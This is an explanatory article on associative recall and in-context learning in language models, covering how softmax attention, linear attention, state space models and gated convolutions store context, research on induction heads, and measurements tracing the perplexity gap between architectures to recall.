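# Associative recall, in-context learning and the performance gap between language-model architectures

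## What associative recall is, and how language models store their context

Associative recall is the retrieval of a value from earlier in the current text when its key appears again. In the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 A, each letter is a key and the digit after it is that key's value. After the last A, a model should answer 4, because 4 followed the first A. General knowledge doesn't help, because the link between A and 4 exists only in this sequence.

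The same task arises in ordinary prose. Suppose a passage explains that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries", and a later sentence begins "Hakuna Matata means no". Even a reader who had never seen the phrase could use the earlier passage to supply the next word, "worries". Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Zoology*, a comparison of 17 language models, to illustrate a skill at which, they argued, the standard design, the Transformer, beats designs that need less computation. The Transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier piece of the text, while many of the alternatives compress the text into a memory of fixed size.

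Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, define associative recall as retrieval from a related partial cue, so the cue need not be an exact repeat of earlier text. In their example, a reader who learns that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen can then answer a question about where it is.

### Prediction, loss and in-context learning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, a widely used open model, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. At each position the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

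Researchers score these predictions by loss, the average surprise per token. The surprise at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A model that recalls the earlier passage might give "worries" a probability of 0.9, for a surprise of 0.11 nats, while one that fails to recall it might give 0.05, for 3.0 nats. Recall can therefore change the loss noticeably even if few tokens depend on it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A loss of 2.40 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 11, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 11 equally likely tokens.

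The term "in-context learning" has a narrow sense and a wide one. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) uses the narrow sense, the ability to learn a new task from demonstrations in the input, such as translating an English word into French after seeing several translated examples. The wide sense covers any use of earlier text that improves later predictions while the weights stay the same. Recalling "worries" is in-context learning only in the wide sense, because it involves no new task.

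### How softmax attention finds the answer

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. One part of each layer moves information between positions, and another part processes each position separately. The competing architectures differ mainly in the part that moves information. Arora and colleagues changed only that part and used the same design for the rest of the network, so that any difference in the results would come from the change.

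Transformers move information with softmax attention. For the current token, with vector x_t, the layer computes a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t by multiplying x_t by three different learned matrices. It adds k_t and v_t to a store that already holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens. It then takes the dot product of q_t with every stored key, which yields one similarity score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and it magnifies the differences between them. The output o_t is the average of the stored values under those weights:

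o_t = Σ_i w_i v_i, with w_i = exp(q_t · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j)

To apply this to A 4 B 3 C 6 A, suppose for simplicity that the store holds one key and one value for each pair, and that the query from the last A scores 5 against the key for A and 0 against the keys for B and C. Softmax gives the first pair a weight of about 0.987 and the other two about 0.007 each. The output is almost exactly the value vector for 4, which later parts of the network turn into a prediction.

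The simplification leaves out a step. In the real sequence A and 4 are separate tokens, so the network must first mark the position of the 4 as the one that came after an A. Transformers can do this with a head (one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer) that passes each token's identity to the next position. In a later layer, an induction head can then use the mark to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Many other architectures mark positions with a short convolution, a filter over the last few tokens, placed before the main step.

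Softmax attention can recall the pair at any distance because it discards nothing, but its store grows by one key and one value in every layer for each new token. It also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

### Linear attention and other compressed memories

Linear attention removes the softmax. The output becomes a plain sum in which each stored value counts in proportion to the dot product of its key with the query. The query is the same in every term of that sum, so the layer can add up the products of keys and values in advance, before any query arrives. It keeps a single matrix S_t and updates it once per token:

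S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T, with output o_t = S_t^T q_t

Here k_t v_t^T is the outer product, a table that holds every entry of the key multiplied by every entry of the value. After three pairs the matrix is the sum of three such tables. Reading it with the query for A returns

(k_A · q) v_4 + (k_B · q) v_3 + (k_C · q) v_6

If the three keys are perpendicular vectors of length one and the query equals k_A, the last two terms vanish and the output is v_4. If the key for B instead has a dot product of 0.3 with the query, the output is v_4 plus 0.3 times v_3. This unwanted term is interference between stored pairs. Softmax would have shrunk it, but linear attention does not.

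The matrix stays the same size however long the text grows, so linear attention is a fixed-state model. Its state size, written S, is the number of entries it stores as memory. For example, one matrix of 128 rows and 128 columns gives a state size of 16,384. Later designs changed how the model updates the matrix with new pairs.

A forget gate multiplies the old matrix by a number α_t between 0 and 1 before adding the new pair:

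S_t = α_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T

The model computes the gate α_t from the current input. The gate stops the entries from growing without limit and gives more weight to recent text. If α_t stays at 0.9, a pair from 100 tokens back keeps about 0.00003 of its original strength, compared with about 0.90 if α_t stays at 0.999. To recall pairs from far back, the model must therefore learn gates very close to 1.

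The delta rule erases selectively. It first removes what the memory held for the current key and then writes the new value, with a write strength β_t between 0 and 1:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_{t-1} + β_t k_t v_t^T

Suppose the sequence continues A 4 B 3 C 6 A 7, so that A has a new value. Plain linear attention now returns the sum of the vectors for 4 and 7 when queried with A. The delta rule, with β_t at 1 and a key of length one, returns only the vector for 7, and it leaves the values of B and C unchanged if their keys are perpendicular to A's. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) introduced an update of this kind to address the limited capacity of linear attention. Training with it was slow until *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) introduced an algorithm that processes the positions of a text in parallel.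 Gated DeltaNet, a later design, combines the delta rule with a forget gate.

State space models (SSMs) came to a similar place from the theory of dynamical systems. An SSM is a recurrent layer that updates its memory linearly, and in a common form the memory is a vector s_t:

s_t = r_t ⊙ s_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ x_t

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector r_t sets how much of each old entry to keep, and i_t sets how much of the input to add. In early SSMs, both vectors were the same for every token. Mamba, the best-known SSM, computes them from the current token and a few before it. Its successor, Mamba-2, stores its memory as a matrix. Shin (2026) writes the Mamba-2 update in exactly the form of linear attention with a forget gate in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*.

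Gated convolutions build on the convolution, which computes each output as a weighted sum of earlier inputs, where the weight of an input depends only on how many positions back it lies. This makes recall difficult. After A 4 B 3 C 6, the answer lies five positions back if the next token is A, three if it is B and one if it is C, and no fixed filter can pick out the right distance in every case. Gating, used in models such as H3 and Hyena, adds some dependence on content by multiplying the filter's result by a projection of the input. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced H3, describes how one layer could store a key-value pair. A first multiplication writes the value to long-term memory only if the previous token was the key, and a second outputs it only if the current token is that key.

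### Why a fixed memory is attractive

The savings are easiest to see in a hybrid model, which combines fixed-state or convolution layers with some softmax attention layers. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba, has 24 layers of Gated DeltaNet and 8 of softmax attention. By Shin's formulas, the 8 softmax layers add 16,384 numbers to memory per token of text, while the 24 fixed-state layers hold about 12.6 million numbers in total, regardless of the text's length. The two kinds of layer use equal memory at 768 tokens, a page or two of prose. At 32,768 tokens, the softmax layers' memory is about 43 times as large as that of the fixed-state layers. If all 32 layers used softmax attention of the same dimensions, memory would grow by 65,536 numbers per token.

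The saving begins well before 768 tokens. If the 24 fixed-state layers were softmax layers instead, they would add 49,152 numbers per token, and their store would exceed the fixed memory's 12.6 million numbers at about 256 tokens. The fixed memory takes more room only on shorter texts. Its advantage grows with length, so it matters most in long documents and sessions, where a model also has the most to recall. Kimi Linear and Nemotron, two other open model families, also mix the layer types, which shows that developers value the savings but have kept some softmax attention.

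### Origins of the idea

Associative recall is much older than language models. According to The Gradient's *Don't Forget About Associative Memories*, Karl Steinbuch proposed the first associative memory in computer science in 1961, a hardware grid that strengthened the connections between an input pattern and its label. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that other devices could improve on the hologram as a model of such a memory. Their associative net linked pairs of patterns, and they derived an upper limit on its useful capacity. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that recovers a whole memory from any sufficiently large part of it. It can hold only about 0.15 patterns per neuron before recall degrades. In all these systems, many memories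 share one set of connections, as many pairs share the matrix S_t in linear attention.

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) made recall a test for trainable networks. A network received two to six items, each made of three random six-bit vectors, then received one of them again and had to produce the item that had followed it. The paper's own design had a separate memory of 128 slots. It searched this memory by comparing a key with every slot and applying a softmax to the similarities, much as Transformers now do. It learned the task almost perfectly within about 30,000 training sequences, while an LSTM, the leading recurrent network of the time, still made errors after a million. Both networks had memories of fixed size, so the result is evidence for addressing by content but not much evidence about memories that grow.

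*Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) gave the test nearly its present form. Given a string such as c9k8j3f1??c, the network had to answer 9. Ba and colleagues added a matrix to a simple recurrent network. At each step the matrix decays by a constant factor, then gains the outer product of the network's current activity with itself. Apart from the constant factor and the use of one vector as both key and value, this is linear attention with a forget gate. The paper also proved that reading the matrix is equivalent to attending to past activity, with less weight on older steps. With 20 recurrent units, the network erred on 1.8% of test strings, against 60.8% for an LSTM. But a matrix for 20 units has 400 entries, while an LSTM of that width carries 40 numbers from step to step, so the difference in error reflects the amount of memory as much as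 the design. With 100 units, neither network made errors.

Both experiments test single-query recall, in which the model is given several pairs and must return one value at the end. Researchers have since introduced multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which includes many queries in one sequence.

### The argument in three claims

Language-model researchers now use this old test to argue about architecture. Their argument combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

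According to Fu and colleagues, Catherine Olsson and her co-authors hold that Transformers' ability to solve such recall tasks accounts for most of their in-context learning. If this causal claim is right, disabling the recall mechanism in a trained model should also damage its in-context learning. Finding both abilities in the same models is weaker evidence, because both could result from better training in general.

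Arora and colleagues' central claim is that poor recall explains the performance gap between architectures. They found that gated convolutions had worse perplexity than softmax attention, and they traced most of the deficit to tokens that a model could have recalled from earlier in the text. The claim implies that the architectures should perform almost equally on all other tokens, and that a weaker model should catch up once its recall improves.

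*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) records the common explanation that recurrent models recall poorly because they compress the past into a state of fixed size. This must be true at some length, since a finite matrix cannot hold an unlimited number of pairs. Whether the limit matters at the sizes and text lengths people use is an open question, and Lindqvist and Orvieto doubt that it does. In their experiments, single linear-attention layers learned to retrieve thousands of pairs when trained directly on the task, but ordinary language-model training did not reliably bring out this ability.

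One of these claims can be true while another is false. Poor recall might explain the gap in perplexity but have little to do with learning a new task from demonstrations. If training limits recall, the gap is real, but a fixed-state model could narrow it without more memory.

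## Studies of trained Transformers: does copying from context explain in-context learning?

The claim that recall underlies in-context learning comes from a study of Transformers at the AI company Anthropic. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might carry out most of the in-context learning in large models. Other researchers have since tested the proposal by removing heads from trained models, changing the training text, and giving similar tasks to models without attention. Their verdicts differ largely because the term "in-context learning" covers three abilities:

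- Copying is repeating what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token.
- Late-text gain is predicting tokens better far into a text than near its start.
- Few-shot learning is in-context learning in the narrow sense, doing a new task from a few examples.

### How an induction head copies

Olsson and colleagues illustrated copying by induction heads with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursleys" appears several times. In their models, "The Dursleys" is four tokens, and the last two are "urs" and "leys".

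A previous-token head passes each token's identity to the next position, so the vector at "leys" records that "urs" came before. When "urs" appears again some sentences later, the induction head builds its query from this token. Its keys come from the records of preceding tokens, so the query matches the key at "leys". The value there encodes "leys" itself, and the head adds it to its output, which raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

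This form of associative recall works even for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training, because it only requires the current token to match an earlier one. A standard Transformer needs at least two layers to do it, since the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. GPT-2 also shows signs of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head attends to the position after each copy.

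Researchers identify induction heads by a prefix-matching score. They feed the model a sequence of random tokens, often 50, and then repeat it. For each token in the repeat, they measure how much of its attention each head puts on the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A head that always attends only to that token scores 1. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on phrases it remembers from training. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), removing both previous-token heads from a model cut the score of one induction head from 0.70 to 0.01, which confirms that this induction head depends on them.

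### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured late-text gain, a model's loss at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. This is how much 450 more tokens of context lower the loss.

They tracked this gain during the training of 34 Transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the gain was below 0.15 nats until the model had been trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

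Induction heads formed during the same period of training, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models went through none of these changes. Changes in the predictions for individual tokens were consistent with copying. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearance. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

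The timing doesn't prove that induction heads caused the gain. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that models might learn to combine layers in general at this stage, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. They therefore ran two kinds of intervention.

In the first, they changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key of the current token with the key of the token before it:

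k_j ← σ(a) k_j + (1 − σ(a)) k_{j−1}

Here a is a learned number for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The change gives a single layer the information that a previous-token head would normally supply. One-layer models then developed the late-text gain they had lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier.

In the second, they removed (ablated) individual heads from trained models and measured the gain again. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all of the gain came from induction heads, which is strong causal evidence. The results were less certain for small models that also contained MLPs, the usual position-by-position layers. Removing induction heads reduced the gain in these models, but some of it could come from interactions between attention and MLP layers, which are hard to attribute to single heads.

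For large models, the evidence was correlational. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models and had only about 15 training snapshots of each. They argued instead by analogy with small models, which went through the same changes during training. They also found induction heads in large models that did more than copy. One head in a 40-layer model attended to the matching word when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another sorted lines such as "April frog" and "purple snake" by type and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These examples make a broader role for induction heads plausible but don't measure how much in-context learning depends on that role.

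Olsson and colleagues found that the gain from context settled near 0.4 nats whether a model had two layers or 13 billion parameters. This should have raised doubts about their evidence on large models, because few-shot ability improves with scale and a score that stays constant can't be a good measure of it. They also found that large models get most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, before the measurement began at the 50th token.

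### Copying and late-text gain

Later ablations show that induction heads cause copying in larger models too. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) used sequences made of repeating chunks. The chunks contained the same random tokens in different orders, so the correct next token depended on the chunk. They set the output of every induction head to zero in three open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance accuracy, and the one with 3 billion lost much of its accuracy. Removing an equal number of other heads had little effect.

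Some induction heads in the later layers also learned to choose between successors of the same token. In a passage that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, these heads put more attention on "Antonio" when the text returned to the Alamo. Saanum and colleagues traced this ability to heads that carry forward information about the preceding tokens. When they removed one of those heads, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors of the current token but barely favored the one from the right chunk.

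Copying in Transformers relies on more than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models. In three of them, this damaged copying significantly more than removing random heads did, while in the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or absent. Removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. The number of induction heads is also a poor measure of how well a model copies. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a dedicated copying component reproduced random sequences better than ordinary Transformers of the same size, despite having only 4 induction heads to the Transformers' 13 to 15.

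Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the link between copying and late-text gain more directly in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two Transformers with one billion parameters on the same text, one of them normally. For the other, they ignored the loss at every token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the same context, such as "leys" after a repeated "urs". This removed the reward for copying at 31.7% of all training tokens.

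The second model learned to copy much less. At the end of training, its accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% below the normal model's. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model in which they ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, copying accuracy was 93.5% for the control, 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the copy-suppressed model.

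Suppressing copying also removed the late-text gain. The gain jumped early in the normal model's training, as Olsson and colleagues had seen, but worsened over time in the copy-suppressed model. When Şahin and colleagues looked only at positions where copying could not supply the answer, the normal model showed no jump either, and the two models had similar gains. The abrupt change early in training therefore comes mainly from the model learning to copy.

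The two models also differed in loss on held-out text, which at step 5,000 was 2.67 nats for the normal model and 3.76 for the copy-suppressed one. This gap exaggerates the value of copying, because training discouraged the copy-suppressed model from repeating earlier text. Among the tokens that still counted toward its training loss, the correct token was never the one that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the copy-suppressed model, six lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the normal model.

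Ablations of fully trained models give weaker support. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studied 12 open Transformers with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced late-text gain more than removing the heads most important for few-shot learning, but the difference shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had no more effect than removing random heads. Ablation may understate the role of induction heads when several do the same job, because the remaining heads can compensate for those removed.

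*What Survives the Reset* also measured how long a ready-made induction circuit helps. After 10 million words of regular training, a model pretrained on a separate body of text had 45% lower perplexity than a model started from random weights. Transplanting only the pretrained model's induction circuit into a random model recovered about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words. By 300 million words, the pretrained model's advantage had shrunk to 1%, as expected if an ordinary Transformer soon learns to copy from its data. Copying matters a great deal for loss, but most Transformers learn it so early that it doesn't distinguish them from one another.

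### Learning new tasks from examples

Copying from the prompt can solve some few-shot tasks but not others. In "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the answer is "pen", which is already in the prompt. In "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo", which the model must supply from knowledge stored in its weights.

Early ablations suggested that induction heads are important for few-shot learning. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) found that about 70% of the attention heads in OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters, could be removed with little loss across 14 tasks. The heads that mattered overlapped with the induction heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract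 patterns fell by up to about 32%, close to random guessing, and the examples in the prompt almost stopped helping on language tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt found a different explanation. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples demonstrate, such as "name the capital". To find function vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it raised the probability of the correct answer.

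Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly separate. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of each kind did not overlap at all, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the two scores are correlated, and the strongest function vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that encode the task.

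To separate the effects of the two kinds of heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and then did the reverse. They tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered performance about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it a lot. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. These results weaken the evidence for copying from earlier ablations of large models, though experiments by Saanum and colleagues indicate that pattern-matching tasks may still depend on induction heads.

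Copying could still matter earlier in training. In the seven models for which Yin and Steinhardt had training snapshots, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism that function vector heads use.

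The copy-suppressed model of Şahin and colleagues tests this idea. It had only one head with a prefix-matching score above 80%, while the normal model had 12 of 128. Function vector heads still developed in it, and it began to solve tasks like "Egypt: Cairo" at about the same point in training as the normal model. Over 34 such tasks with five examples each, it averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the normal model.

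In tasks with few possible answers, the correct one may appear among the examples by chance, and the normal model can copy it. When Şahin and colleagues left out examples with the same answer as the question, the normal model's score fell to 15.1%, while the copy-suppressed model scored 22.1%. Literal copying is therefore neither the main mechanism of this kind of few-shot learning nor a necessary first stage.

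The test is limited by its use of one-billion-parameter models, which are poor at these tasks in absolute terms, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar trends. Suppression was also incomplete and targeted only exact repeats of token pairs, so recall by meaning could survive it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words rather than single tokens and carry out tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Şahin and colleagues found that concept-level heads still formed in their copy-suppressed model. Their results count against token-by-token copying as the basis of few-shot learning, but don't show how much few-shot learning depends on looser retrieval from context.

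### Repetition in the training text

Copying helps only if the training text repeats itself, and two groups of researchers have measured how much repetition is enough. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained two-layer Transformers on artificial text. They controlled how often a token recurs (frequency) and how often the recurring token is followed by the same token as before (reliability).

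Across 60 combinations of frequency (how often a token recurs in the context) and reliability (how often it recurs with the same successor), induction heads formed only when both were high enough, and reliability mattered more. At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed at every reliability above 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. This makes sense because a token that keeps returning with a different successor gives the model nothing useful to copy.

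Aoyama and colleagues also found a formula for when induction heads appear in training on natural text. If B is the number of sequences in each training batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens, the number of tokens the model reads before they appear is about

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

N is about 46 million with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens and about 820 million with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size did not improve the prediction. The whole model's accuracy at recalling a repeated pair jumped shortly after the head scores did, as expected if the heads do the recall.

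Reliable copying may take longer. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024), a model's accuracy at copying from its context surged at 15 billion training tokens, well after its training loss levelled off at about 5 billion. The surge came after around 38,000 updates whatever the batch size, whereas in the formula of Aoyama and colleagues larger batches need fewer updates. The studies used different measures, and a head can attend to the right place well before the model reliably gives the right answer.

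Repetition also encourages few-shot learning when the task requires matching. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence held eight labelled images, followed by one more image for the model to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or look them up in the sequence. In "bursty" sequences, the character to be labelled appeared three times among the examples. They then tested the model on characters it had never seen, with randomly assigned labels, so it could succeed only by looking up the labels in the sequence.

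Transformers learned to look up a character's label in the context only when training included many bursty sequences and a large number of rare characters. Few-shot accuracy rose as the number of characters increased from 100 to 1,600, because memorising each one's label became harder. In most conditions, models that looked labels up were worse at memorising them. Models did both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural language.

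Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, failed this test on the same data with the same number of parameters. Chan and colleagues concluded that in-context learning needs both the right data and the right architecture. But their task is close to associative recall, with an image as the key and its label as the value, so a recurrent network's compressed memory would be a handicap.

### Tasks that need no lookup

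In few-shot regression, the model is given pairs of an input x and a number y, where y is a weighted sum of the entries of x and the weights change from one sequence to the next. It must predict y for a new x. The best solution doesn't require storing the individual examples, because ordinary least squares needs only two running totals, the sum of x x^T and the sum of y x. For inputs with 20 entries, these totals contain 420 numbers no matter how many examples there are, so a fixed-state model could in principle store them all.

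Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, trained Mamba and Transformers from scratch on a range of in-context learning tasks, with about the same number of parameters. Mamba matched the Transformer on linear regression with 20-entry inputs and on predicting the output of small random neural networks. They also tested a form of MQAR in which each key and value is a new random vector, with 32 pairs and 16 queries. Mamba's mean squared error was 0.15, while the Transformer's was below 0.0001. Mamba thus learned regression in context although it could not look up vectors accurately.

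Mamba did better than the Transformer on some tasks and worse on others. In sparse parity, each input is ten values of +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of two of them, whose positions the model must infer from the examples. A two-layer Mamba solved the task, but Transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than guessing after a million training steps. The Transformer did better at predicting the output of decision trees. In regression with misleading examples, Mamba was better at ignoring many identical ones, and the Transformer was better when they varied.

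Park and colleagues also tested models on artificial languages. In RegBench, a model must infer the rules of a new formal language from strings written in it. After 15 passes through the training data, the Transformer's next tokens were valid 92.6% of the time and Mamba's 69.4%. After 120 passes, the figures were 98.9% and 87.8%. According to Saanum and colleagues, earlier work on such languages found that Transformers use induction heads that match the last two tokens, so lookup helps on this task. On GINC, another artificial-language benchmark, the Transformer had lower perplexity than Mamba (4.14 against 4.57), but Mamba's few-shot accuracy was no worse (87.1% against the Transformer's 84.2%, with overlapping error ranges). An LSTM was more accurate than both, at 96.4%.

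These models were each trained on one task, so the results show what an architecture can learn but not what it picks up from ordinary text. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) also tested natural-language tasks in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* and found that Mamba closely matched Transformers on these and on simple function learning. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) proves that Mamba can learn functions that depend on the input through a single hidden direction, with about as many examples as a softmax Transformer needs. The proof assumes a simplified model and negligible forgetting.

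Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, isolated the effect of lookup by adding it to regression. They scored each model by its regret, the total extra loss over a sequence compared with the best possible predictor. For plain regression, they compared one-layer linear attention with one-layer SSMs whose update is the same at every step. Both can weight past evidence only by its age. The SSM achieves the lowest regret possible under that restriction on long sequences, and linear attention has at least 15% more.

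After training, Mamba-2 did better than the Transformer on a task where recent evidence counts most, and the Transformer's regret was 4.3 times as high. The Transformer did better on a task where all evidence counts equally, and Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times as high. Different starting weights largely closed both gaps, so the models differed in what they learned easily, not in what they could represent.

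In the version with lookup, each y belongs to an earlier x in the sequence, and a key identifies which one. The keys come in random order, so the distance to the matching x varies. Softmax attention can handle R different keys with vectors whose dimension grows only with the logarithm of R, because it compares the query with stored tokens directly. The SSMs in the analysis need a memory that grows roughly in proportion to R. Linear attention with a fixed number of layers fails at any width.

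Experiments with two-layer models on a related reward-prediction task gave similar results. Arda and colleagues measured the smallest width at which each model closed 80% of the gap between a predictor that ignores the history and the best possible predictor. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the Transformer's required width stayed between 10 and 24, while Mamba-2's grew rapidly.

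## Measurements on real text: where the weaker architectures lose

On artificial tasks with many keys, fixed-state models need a larger memory than Transformers. Their disadvantage on ordinary text depends on how often the text requires a lookup and how much worse they do when it does. Arora and colleagues measured both in 2023 and attributed 82% of the gap between architectures to recall. In 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto applied the same rule to newer designs. They also found the largest deficit on tokens that require recall, but these tokens accounted for a much smaller part of the total gap.

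### The 2023 comparison

Arora and colleagues trained their 17 models from scratch, using five kinds of layer to move information between positions: softmax attention, H3, Hyena, RWKV and a plain long convolution with no gating. They grouped RWKV, a recurrent network, with H3 and Hyena because its update can also be written as a gated convolution. They built each kind at about 70, 160 and 360 million parameters and trained these 15 models on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of text that includes web pages, scientific papers and code. The other two, a Transformer and a Hyena model, had 1.4 billion parameters each and were trained on 50 billion tokens.

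The Transformer had the lowest perplexity at every size. The best gated convolution trailed it by 2.14 points at 70 million parameters, 0.59 at 160 million and 0.35 at 360 million. To find where the difference came from, Arora and colleagues sorted more than 10 million tokens of held-out text into two groups. A token is an AR hit if it meets two conditions:

- It completes a pair of adjacent tokens that already appeared in the same context.
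- That pair occurs at most 1,250 times in the 10 billion training tokens.

The second condition removes pairs such as "Barack Obama", which a model can memorise in training and complete without an earlier mention in the text. AR hits made up 6.4% of the tokens. One came from a story that mentions a bistro called the Maison Bergey and mentions it again more than 700 tokens later. At the second mention, the Transformer predicted the pieces of "Bergey" correctly and RWKV did not.

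The table gives the perplexities at the middle size and the share of each model's gap that Arora and colleagues attributed to AR hits.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | All tokens | AR hits | Other tokens | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 125 | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 | – |
| Hyena | 158 | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% |
| RWKV | 169 | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 | 100% |
| H3 | 168 | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88.4% |
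| Plain long convolution | 128 | 16.98 | 25.62 | 16.46 | 40.1% |

A perplexity of 2.16 means the Transformer typically gave the correct token a probability of about 46%, while Hyena's 5.00 corresponds to 20%. On the other tokens, Hyena and RWKV were slightly better than the Transformer.

The deficit grew as the pairs became rarer in the training data. At 360 million parameters, perplexity on AR hits was 1.85 points higher for Hyena than for the Transformer, and 1.84 points higher for RWKV. On pairs that occurred only once in training, where memory of the training text helps least, the differences were 12.0 and 13.2 points.

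### What share of the gap is recall?

The share in the last column comes from this formula:

share = p × (h_m − h_T) / (a_m − a_T)

Here p is the fraction of tokens that are AR hits, h is a model's average loss on those hits, and a is its average loss on all tokens. The subscripts m and T refer to the weaker model and the Transformer. The numerator is the part of the average loss gap that comes from AR hits, and the denominator is the whole gap.

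The losses here are the natural logarithms of the perplexities in the table. Hyena, at 158 million parameters, has a loss of 1.609 nats on AR hits and the Transformer has 0.770, a difference of 0.839. Multiplied by 0.064, this contributes 0.0537 nats to the average. The whole gap is 2.451 − 2.399, or 0.0522 nats, so AR hits account for about 103% of it, which Arora and colleagues cap at 100%.

A share above 100% means that the weaker model did better on the other tokens, as Hyena did. Its small lead there may come from its size, since it had 158 million parameters and the Transformer had 125 million. When both models had 360 million parameters, Hyena was slightly worse on those tokens too.

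The headline figure of 82% matches the mean of the nine shares for H3, Hyena and RWKV at the three smaller sizes. The mean for each size is about 61% at 70 million parameters, 96% at 160 million and 88% at 360 million. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Measuring and Improving Recall in Convolutional Language Models*, covered 14 models and reported an average of 76%. The individual shares vary widely around both averages.

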